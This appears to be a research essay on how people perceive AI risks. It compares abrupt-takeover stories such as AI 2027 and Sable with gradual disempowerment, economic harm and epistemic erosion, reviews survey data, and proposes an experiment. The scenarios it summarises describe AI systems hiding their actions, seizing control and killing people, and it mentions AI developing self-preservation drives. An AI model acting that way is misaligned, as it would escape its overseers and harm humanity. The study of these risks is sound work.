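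Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and officials, which gives ordinary people leverage even in a dictatorship. Police officers can refuse to shoot at a crowd, and a government that wants a skilled workforce has to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-dependent government to today's rentier states, which live off oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Such a government could tax AI companies instead of workers, and use AI for surveillance and policing. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

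Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence over one of these systems can as easily weaken people's position in the others as strengthen it. People could vote for a government that protects workers, but a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and replace more workers.

Well-meant protections can also shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. Citizens keep their standard of living, but they now depend on the government, which no longer needs them. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they see and hear.

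Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and healthier than today but have less and less say over what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make and share more elaborate art than before but have little power in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industry outbids humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, and humanity could eventually die out.

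The argument about governments is probably the best supported, because we can see how existing rentier states treat their citizens. Absolute disempowerment is much more speculative, because it requires people to keep losing power even after the damage is obvious. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out the organised opposition these losses would provoke.

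### Diffuse economic harm

The same changes in the labour market would drive both diffuse economic harm and gradual disempowerment. The two are still worth separating, because workers could lose a great deal even if humans stay firmly in charge of companies and governments.

Total labour income is simply labour's share of the economy multiplied by the size of the economy:

labour income = labour share × total output

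In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units, workers receive 60 per cent, or 60 units. If AI doubles output to 200 while labour's share falls to 40 per cent, workers receive 80 units. On average they are a third richer, even though their share of the economy has shrunk by a third. If their share then falls to 25 per cent with output unchanged, they receive 50 units and are poorer than when they started, although output never fell and there was no recession to alert anyone.

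An average also doesn't show who loses. AI might replace translators one year and paralegals the next, while electricians get a pay rise. Each group that loses work may see this as a problem only in its own trade.

Workers could lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. A strike works because the employer loses output, and an employer with a capable AI system loses much less. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage simply because an AI alternative exists. If they are right, pay and conditions could get worse even for workers AI never replaces, and unemployment figures would not show it.

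Rising wages may be weak evidence that workers are safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation, presumably because people become more productive at the tasks that remain. Wages then collapse before AI has taken over every task. On that model, the harm might not stay gradual.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) imagines a more extreme version. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of global wealth. Governments fail to fund an adequate basic income because companies resist the necessary taxes. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, chose these figures for a thought experiment. They illustrate what severe economic harm might look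 like but are not evidence of how likely it is.

### Epistemic erosion

Convincing fakes create false beliefs, and they also make real evidence hard to trust. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 videos, each showing a different politician taking a bribe. If two are fake, an editor who believes all of them will rarely be wrong. If 50 are fake and nobody can tell which, each video is as likely to be fake as real, and the 50 guilty politicians can all plausibly deny taking bribes.

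Kasirzadeh describes this happening in public and private life. The institutions people depend on to establish facts can no longer reliably tell genuine documents from synthetic ones. In private, people have usually trusted a message because they recognised the sender, and AI can now imitate a friend or relative. AI assistants can also tailor propaganda to one person's prejudices and adjust it as she responds, which older propaganda couldn't do.

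People could sensibly respond to all this by asking an AI what to believe. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get much of their news and analysis from AI systems. For many questions this could be an improvement, since a good assistant may be more accurate than the source it replaces. But people who stop checking claims for themselves will probably get worse at checking them, and then they will struggle to notice when the assistant is wrong. Whoever trains a widely used assistant could also influence millions of people's opinions at once.

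Shared trust is a separate problem from individual accuracy. Two neighbours who read the same newspaper can at least argue about the same article. If each gets a personal account of the news from a different assistant, they may have no source they both trust to settle a dispute. An honest institution can't easily fix this by publishing corrections, because people who distrust it will distrust the corrections too.

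These mechanisms are plausible, but neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues measure how much of this has already happened. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies slowly became more aware of spam, online radicalisation and propaganda bots. They worry that AI will produce new forms of deception faster than people can learn to recognise them, so the scenario depends heavily on that difference in speed.

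### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe in an abrupt, large-scale event. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

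She explains the difference by treating the world as a set of connected systems. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligence spreads its influence through all of them, and each gain in resources helps it make the next. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each cause problems in a few places, and these problems make each other worse. For example, a government that expands surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, weakening its democratic institutions each time. Eventually society can no longer absorb a shock that it would once have survived.

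Kasirzadeh calls her illustration "the perfect storm MISTER", after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. All of these have been getting worse for years when, in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the economic damage leads to riots. After years of fakes and disinformation, people don't believe official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and they drift into regional conflicts and then larger wars.

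She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. This explains why a collapse would spread everywhere, but it does much less to explain why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse because both develop slowly. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario needs a trigger and ends in chaos. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger, and in their relative version, the economy and public services may be working better than ever when people lose their influence.

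The four stories below differ in how long the danger builds up and in how quickly people then suffer.

| Story | Build-up | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sable | at least five months, almost entirely hidden | a tenth of humanity dies within six months, and extinction follows after about three years |
| AI 2027, race ending | about two and a half years between losing control and the attack, while life improves | most people die within hours |
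| Perfect storm MISTER | more than a decade of separate harms that people can see | blackouts at once, then economic collapse and war |
| Gradual disempowerment | no fixed timetable and no jump in AI abilities needed | possibly no single event, and possibly rising living standards |

AI 2027 has a long latency and an extremely fast onset. In Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, many harms are visible early, but most of the destruction comes at the end. "Sudden" and "gradual" are therefore poor labels for whole scenarios. Someone who reads only the last page of the perfect storm would call it sudden, and a reader who follows AI 2027 from the whistleblower to the attack might reasonably call it slow.

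### How people might rate the four scenarios

The ratings in the next table are the author's guesses at the average scores the public would give each scenario on the nine psychometric scales after reading a short description of it. The author avoided 1 and 7 because averages are rarely that extreme. Even nuclear power's averages in 2013 were all between 2 and 6.

| Scale | Abrupt takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Diffuse economic harm | Epistemic erosion |
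|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness (7 = involuntary) | 6: almost nobody has a say in building the AI | 5: people choose to use AI but don't choose the result | 5: employers decide whom to replace | 4: people choose their apps but not the fakes |
| Immediacy (7 = delayed) | 3: people picture the attack and forget the preparation | 6: the losses come long after people adopt AI | 5: layoffs can be quick, but lost bargaining power takes years | 5: one fake misleads at once, but trust declines slowly |
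| Known to the people exposed (7 = not known) | 5: the AI hides what it is doing | 6: prosperity hides the loss of influence | 3: workers notice their pay and job losses | 5: people who believe a fake don't know it |
| Known to science (7 = not known) | 5: it has no precedent and experts disagree | 5: researchers have arguments but few measurements | 3: economists already track wages and jobs | 4: fakes are easier to study than a society's trust |
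| Control through skill or diligence (7 = controllable) | 2: no individual can outwit the AI | 2: people who refuse to use AI fall behind | 3: retraining helps some workers | 4: careful people can check some claims |
| Newness (7 = old) | 2: it is new, although films have made it familiar | 2: people have never been unnecessary before | 4: machines have replaced workers for centuries | 3: propaganda is old but convincing fake people are new |
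| Chronic or catastrophic (7 = kills many at once) | 6: almost everyone dies together | 3: it affects everyone but has no single moment | 2: it hits one household or trade at a time | 2: it consists of countless small deceptions |
| Common or dread (7 = dread) | 5: it is terrifying to those who don't dismiss it as science fiction | 4: losing control is disturbing but comfort is reassuring | 4: people fear losing their income but know the risk | 3: people are used to misinformation |
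| Severity of consequences (7 = certain to be fatal) | 6: both takeover stories end in extinction | 3: only the absolute version need kill people | 2: poverty shortens lives but seldom kills quickly | 2: false beliefs kill indirectly, for example through bad medical advice |

Abrupt takeover will probably score highest for fatality and for killing many people at once. Its dread score is much harder to predict. If half the participants find the idea terrifying and half find it silly, the average will be moderate even though few participants gave a moderate score.

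If these guesses are roughly right, abrupt takeover and gradual disempowerment will score about the same for control but differ by three points on delay, concentration and fatality. If a survey found more dread of the takeover, we couldn't tell whether speed was the reason. The deaths would be a better explanation, since in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, dread was much more closely related to fatality than to delay. Gradual disempowerment might also provoke more dread than we would expect from its slowness, because people would have so little control over it.

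The scales fit some of these scenarios badly, mainly because their designers were thinking about hazards that kill people. The severity and chronic–catastrophic scales both concern deaths, so neither can measure the loss of everyone's political influence within a generation.

The control scale assumes that a person's own skill or diligence could protect her. Someone who checks every source can keep her beliefs fairly accurate, but she still lives under the government her misinformed neighbours elect. The delay scale assumes that people know when their exposure started. A participant rating the AI 2027 scenario could answer "delayed" by counting from the release of Agent-5, or "immediate" by counting from the chemical spray.

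Participants will probably answer anyway, as they did when Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey asked how fatal fake news is, but we can't tell from their answers what they had in mind. Researchers could replace "fatal" with a broader word such as "ruinous", but they could then no longer compare the ratings directly with those for nuclear power, smoking and the other original hazards.

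## Which AI risks do people worry about most?

In surveys about AI, people worry most about harms that have already begun, such as misinformation and scams, and the scenarios closest to a takeover rank well below them. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which dread and suddenness decide what people worry about, because an abrupt takeover would then rank first. It doesn't show which outcome people think would be worst, because most surveys ask about worry, which also depends on how likely and how near a harm seems.

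### Sixteen concerns about AI

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 people in the United States, run by Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making. In October 2025, respondents rated their concern about 16 issues on a five-point scale. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job losses, concentration of power and autonomous weapons came next. Ceding more and more control to AI ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, one place above low-quality AI content.

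Those two items are the closest the survey has to gradual disempowerment and abrupt takeover, but the higher score for ceding control is only weak evidence that people worry more about losing control slowly. The top three concerns stood clearly apart from the bottom 12, but both control items fell in a broad middle group where neighbouring scores were often too close to separate. Neither item's definition mentioned speed, and the wording differed in other ways. Clearer Thinking defined superintelligence as a "hypothetical scenario" that could harm humanity, and ceding control as something that leads to people having less agency. Participants may have rated ceding control higher just because it sounded more certain.

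About half the participants also read a longer description of each issue. The superintelligence description involved a billion AIs working together and ended with the possible end of all life on Earth, while the one for ceding control covered online advertising and YouTube recommendations. Across all 16 issues, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which wasn't statistically significant. Frightening detail therefore doesn't seem to raise concern much, but Travis M. reports the effect only for the 16 issues together, so the superintelligence description could have had a larger effect.

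People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others. A single general factor explained about half the variance in the answers, and the average correlation between two concerns was 0.48. If every pair correlated at exactly that level, the first factor would explain almost the same share:

(1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.51

This is compatible with dread risk and unknown risk, which describe differences between hazards rather than between people. A very anxious person and a very calm one could still agree on which AI risk is worst.

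Dread also doesn't reliably predict how AI ranks in perceived risk among other digital hazards. Carbone and colleagues collected Italian workers' ratings of seven hazards, and average dread and average risk correlated at about 0.75 across them. But generative AI had a low risk score and a slightly above-average dread score (4.39 out of 7).

### Do warnings about extinction reduce other worries?

Some critics of AI safety argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. If they are right, a dramatic scenario could affect how people see slow harms even when it isn't the risk they worry about most.

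Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories about AI in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five headlines about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none.

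The next table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Asterisks mark the effects that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
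| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. This may be because alarming news about AI raises a general level of worry, which the correlations in the Clearer Thinking survey also suggest.

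The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only real evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The third study was larger and found a small rise. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. Distraction could happen outside public opinion too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention. For example, a minister could spend her whole AI budget on preventing a takeover even if voters remained as worried as ever about deepfakes.

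### How bad would each outcome be?

Hoes and Gilardi also came close to measuring perceived severity. They asked participants how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third study, participants rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact.

Human extinction and biased algorithms probably got similar scores because the question asked how "significant" each outcome would be rather than how bad. Good outcomes, such as a cure for cancer, can also be extremely significant, and participants gave the benefits of AI about the same impact score. The question therefore measures how much an outcome would matter, whether good or bad, and people seem to think everything about AI matters a lot.

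Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 one-line scenarios about AI in ten years' time. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative "assuming this development comes true". The last question is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring perceived severity.

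All scores below run from −100 to +100, so a likelihood of 0 is the midpoint and a value of −100 is the most negative rating possible.

| In 10 years, AI… | Likelihood (public) | Personal risk (public) | Value if true (public) | Value if true (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −66 | −92 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −51 | −67 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 63 | −50 | −29 |
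| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −46 | −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 | −81 |
| controls what messages we receive | 52 | 56 | −41 | −40 |
| divides society | 42 | 47 | −40 | −78 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −34 | 3 |

The public rated criminal misuse of AI as considerably worse than the destruction of humanity. About 230 people rated each scenario, so the 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The public also rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk than losing jobs to AI.

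These ratings don't show that Germans would prefer extinction to fraud. Participants may have rated extinction less severely because they didn't believe it would happen, even though the question told them to assume it. But across all 71 scenarios, the public's ratings of likelihood and value were barely correlated (0.05), so disbelief probably isn't the whole explanation. Many participants may also have answered quickly and not taken an outlandish scenario seriously. They gave the destruction of humanity a usefulness score of −29, about the same as AI making decisions about hiring and firing. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such short scenarios capture emotional reactions more than careful thought.

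The experts' answers are easier to believe. They considered extinction extremely unlikely (−76) and extremely bad (−81). They gave criminal misuse a slightly worse score than extinction, but only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so that difference could easily be noise.

The question about personal risk might also fail to capture much of what people dislike about a slow loss of political influence, which is mainly a harm to society. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55 per cent of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35 per cent about its effects on their own lives. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risks to society, but left those answers out of their analysis because they closely matched the answers about personal risk.

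The German ratings give little sign that people disapprove most strongly of sudden disasters. AI making political decisions, which could happen gradually and kill nobody, got a slightly worse value score than extinction. This is only weak evidence, because the extinction score is so hard to interpret.

### What experts worry about

Experts who study AI risk give sudden and slow harms similar ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from many countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause each level of harm by 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

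If governments and companies took no extra precautions, the experts expected the most severe harm from these five:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

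Weapons and cyberattacks could cause a sudden disaster, while centralisation of power and false information would probably do damage over years. These risks have nearly the same average severity scores. Their estimated chances of causing a catastrophe differ more, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

"Severity" in this study also includes likelihood. It is the average over everything an expert thinks might happen, so two very different risks can end up with the same score. Suppose one risk has an even chance of causing level 3 or level 4 harm, and another has an even chance of causing level 2 or level 5:

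0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5

The first can't cause a catastrophe at all, and the second has a 50 per cent chance of causing one.

The scale also can't separate extinction from much smaller catastrophes, because its top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. The top level also includes harms that don't kill people, such as the global collapse of democracy, so the scale is fairer to gradual disempowerment than the "severity of consequences" scale of the 1970s, which is only about death. But Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally bad.

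All the experts were also asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). "Loss of consensus reality", which is close to epistemic erosion, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the most popular choice had only about twice the support expected by chance.

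The experts' concerns didn't always match their own severity scores. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth in severity. This may be partly because experts judged severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may also care about things the severity scale leaves out. Gradual dependence on AI is a plausible example, since it could be very serious without causing anything people would count as damage by 2030.

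The five-year limit is a bigger problem for this comparison than the wording. A takeover could be complete by 2030, but a loss of influence that takes 30 years would have barely started. The ten-year limits in the studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Brauner and colleagues create the same problem. An expert who thought gradual disempowerment was very likely and terrible could still give it a low score in all three studies.

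People can also be concerned about a risk and believe that it is exaggerated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he contacted. Around 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

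Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool without goals of its own that people could simply turn off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two groups disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, but we can infer little from this about how bad each group thinks losing control would be.

### The standard extinction question

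The best-known figures on expert opinion come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent gave a probability above 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

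Answers to the basic version varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers ranging from 0 to 70 per cent.

Journalists and campaigners often quote these figures as the chance that AI will kill everyone. But the question combines at least four possibilities:

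answer = P(sudden extinction) + P(gradual extinction) + P(sudden disempowerment) + P(gradual disempowerment)

Here "disempowerment" means that humans lose control but survive. A researcher thinking of an abrupt takeover and another thinking of a slow decline with no deaths could both answer 10 per cent, and nobody could tell from their answers which outcome each had in mind.

The word "similarly" means respondents should count disempowerment only if it would be about as severe and permanent as extinction. Suppose two researchers both think there's a 30 per cent chance that humans will permanently lose influence while staying rich and healthy. If one considers that as bad as extinction and the other doesn't, the first should include the 30 per cent and the second should leave it out. Their answers would then differ because they disagree about severity, although the question appears to be only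 about probability.

People's answers to the question probably also depend on which story they have just heard. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a version of it at Soares's Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and told respondents to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. These respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so they aren't typical of the public.

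The audience had just spent an hour on a book about superhuman AI killing everyone, so they presumably had extinction in mind. An audience that had just heard a talk about gradual disempowerment might have given a similar number while thinking of something very different.

A follow-up question about causes would help a little to show whether people have a sudden or a gradual catastrophe in mind. Kauk put the standard question to 241 language models and also asked them to choose the most likely cause. They chose rogue AI in 88 per cent of answers and an AI race in 10 per cent. Of the four options, the race was the closest to gradual disempowerment, because its description included companies replacing workers and becoming dependent on AI. But as Kauk points out, the models' answers probably reflect what people have written about AI. The cause also doesn't determine how quickly a catastrophe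 happens, since the description of rogue AI included gradual changes in an AI's goals, and a race could end in a sudden war.

### An experiment that would separate speed from harm

None of these studies varied how fast an AI catastrophe happens while keeping the harm the same. No published experiment seems to have done so, although a thorough search might find one. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies of how people see the risks of present-day AI, mostly in health, consumer behaviour and finance. It found little systematic research on how people form those views.

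The questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) is useful because it asks separately about each outcome's likelihood and impact. In its "dystopia" scenario, AI replaces the world's governments and imposes a regime that most people find unacceptable. In its "civilizational collapse" scenario, AI causes so many deaths that governments can't survive. The impact scale runs from negligible to catastrophic, which is better than asking whether an impact is significant. The two scenarios differ in how many people die and what kind of society remains, but neither specifies how quickly the catastrophe happens.

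A direct test could use two short descriptions with the same ending. In both, AI systems make every important political and economic decision by 2060, nobody has died, and people can't regain control of them. In the gradual version, AI takes over an extra 5 per cent of decisions each year from 2040 to 2060. In the sudden version, it takes over all of them in one week.

The date of that week matters, because changing the speed of a harm also changes how long people live with it. By 2060, the gradual version has cost people the equivalent of ten years without any control, since on average they have lost half their control over 20 years. The sudden version could be worse or better than this:

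| Version | Equivalent years without control by 2060 |
|---|---|
| Gradual, 2040 to 2060 | 10 |
| Sudden, in 2040 | 20 |
| Sudden, in 2050 | 10 |
| Sudden, in 2060 | 0 |

Putting the sudden takeover in 2050 makes the totals equal. If both versions started in 2040, participants would have a good reason to call the sudden one worse, and researchers could learn nothing from the result about the effect of suddenness itself.

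Participants will also assume that a slow process leaves time to stop it. To control for this, researchers could tell half of them that it was too late to change course by the time anyone noticed the problem, and tell the other half nothing about this. If only the second half rate the sudden version as worse, they are probably reacting to the lost chance to fix things. If both halves do, speed itself seems to matter.

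A second pair of scenarios should include deaths. For example, AI systems could kill a tenth of humanity in one week in 2050 in one scenario, and at a steady rate from 2040 to 2060 in the other. Comparing the two pairs would show whether suddenness matters only when people die. This is plausible because dread was closely correlated with fatality in the older ratings.

Each participant would first rate a single scenario, so that seeing both versions doesn't reveal the purpose of the study. The first question should be how bad the outcome would be if it happened, followed by separate questions about likelihood, worry and priority for action. Researchers should then check what participants understood from the description, including how many people they thought had died and whether they thought anyone could have reversed the outcome. The German results suggest that many people won't simply accept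 a scenario's assumptions.

Rating scales also have a ceiling. Someone who gives a sudden takeover 10 out of 10 can't give anything a higher score. Choices avoid this problem. After rating their first scenario, participants could read the other version and decide which of the two a government should prevent if it can prevent only one. Researchers would then vary the stated probabilities until a participant found the choice equally hard either way. If she cares only about probability and severity, then at that point:

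severity of sudden ÷ severity of gradual = probability of gradual ÷ probability of sudden

For example, someone who thinks a 10 per cent chance of the sudden version is as bad as a 15 per cent chance of the gradual one treats the sudden version as 1.5 times as bad.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, the experiment would need about 16 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the difference in standard deviations. For a d of 0.2, that's 400 people per group, or 800 in total. Testing whether the effect of speed depends on deaths or on the chance of correction would take about four times as many, or 3,200. A study of this size is practical, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment.

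## Why do slow and diffuse harms draw less alarm?

Slow harms probably draw less alarm than sudden ones partly because there is rarely a clear moment when people notice them. Experiments give this explanation some support, but nearly all of them concern hazards other than AI. Researchers have also proposed that people judge risks by what they hear about in the news, react especially strongly when many people die together, care less about losses that everyone shares, and have a limited capacity for worry. Not all of these explanations imply that sudden harms should cause more alarm. If people care less about shared losses, for example, a takeover that affected all of humanity at once should alarm them less.

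### News and memorable deaths

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call availability. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, asthma and stroke. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed roughly 15 times as many.

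People overestimated most rare causes and underestimated most common ones, whether or not the causes were dramatic. Anyone who was unsure and kept their guesses near the middle might do the same, which explains part of this pattern. But dramatic causes still stood out after the researchers allowed for this.

In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Combs and Slovic then looked for a possible source of the errors in people's estimates. They counted reports of deaths in two local American newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Both ran far more stories about homicide than about disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The newspapers' emphasis resembled the errors in people's estimates.

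The resemblance doesn't show that newspapers caused the mistakes, because editors may print murder stories for readers who already find murder gripping. People also get examples from outside newspapers. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) cites research in which people used cases among their own friends and relatives to judge how common health risks were. Availability explains people's estimates of how common a harm is, which are different from their judgments of how bad it would be.

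### Attention

People may also take slow harms less seriously because they seldom focus on them. Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven (2020), in *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception*, showed 105 students pictures of ten environmental risks, such as deforestation and rising sea levels. Each picture appeared ten times, for one second at a time. Each student was randomly assigned one risk to watch for, and pressed one key when it appeared and another key for any other picture. The students therefore saw all the pictures for equally long but looked out for only one.

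Students rated their target as slightly more severe than the other risks (4.37 against 4.09 on a scale from 0 to 6). When they had to pick one risk for a letter to their representative in Congress, 17 per cent chose the target, compared with an average of 9 per cent for each other risk. A second experiment with 85 American adults made half the pictures targets, so that no single risk looked special, and found a similar difference in severity. In two further experiments, Mrkva and colleagues briefly drew people's eyes towards one of two pictures, for example by flashing a rectangle beside it. People tended to choose that picture as the more severe risk.

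Mrkva and colleagues think attention makes a risk stand out, which makes it more frightening and so makes it seem more severe. Their statistical analysis fits that sequence but can't establish it, since students may have said a picture stood out because it frightened them. The analysis does count against one rival explanation, availability, in which attention makes a risk seem more severe by making it easier to recall. In the first experiment, students recalled their target earlier when they listed the risks from memory, but this didn't account for their higher severity ratings.

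The effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first two experiments. In the second experiment, the effect on fear had shrunk after participants had spent several minutes answering other questions. Years of news coverage could have a much larger effect than a slideshow, or people could get used to the coverage.

A bigger gap is that none of the ten risks was sudden. The experiments show that slow risks seem worse when people attend to them, but not that people attend less to slow risks than to sudden ones. That seems very plausible, since a trend is easier to ignore than an explosion, but it is an additional assumption.

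### Many deaths at once

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,600 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they were afraid to fly. Air travel in October 2001 was 20 per cent lower than a year earlier. Over the last three months of 2001, traffic on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long journeys, was 5.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of 1 per cent before the attacks.

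In each of the 12 months from October 2001, there were more fatal crashes than the average for that month in 1996–2000. After adjusting for a very small rise that had begun before the attacks, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes. Such crashes killed 1.06 people on average:

1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths

This is six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer stresses that it is an estimate, because he couldn't rule out every other cause.

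Researchers have disagreed about the figure ever since. Some reanalysed the last three months of 2001 and found no significant national rise in driving or road deaths, but they found more deaths in the Northeast and suggested that people under stress were driving badly. Their test for extra driving used only nine monthly totals, so it could easily have missed a real increase. Others put the extra deaths in those three months at about 1,000, roughly three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. The attacks therefore probably led to extra road deaths, but the number is very uncertain.

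Besides fear, people had another reason to drive, because new security checks had made flying slower and more annoying. Driving rose most in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant, and closeness to New York mattered less. After bombers killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for two months but didn't drive more, and road deaths didn't rise. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism could explain the difference.

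All this is good evidence that a shocking event can change what people do, but weaker evidence that people react to the concentration of deaths itself. The attacks of 2001 were also deliberate, unfamiliar and on television for weeks. Gigerenzer contrasts them with preventable medical errors, which by one estimate killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals without scaring patients away. But a patient who avoids hospital may die of her illness, while a nervous flyer can usually drive or stay at home. Liang and colleagues' computer game removed most of these differences, because everyone in it faced the same risk from large and small disasters. The strong reaction to a large disaster faded in the game, as it had on American roads.

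### Why might people react to clustered deaths?

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero propose that we especially fear events that kill about as many people as we know. They asked people to imagine a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. Each person saw only one of the three numbers and rated their fear from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, 100 deaths frightened people 1.4 points more than 10 did, but 1,000 deaths frightened them no more than 100 did. The same pattern appeared with other scenarios and in other countries. The thought of losing €1,000 upset people more than losing €100, so they clearly understood that 1,000 is more than 100.

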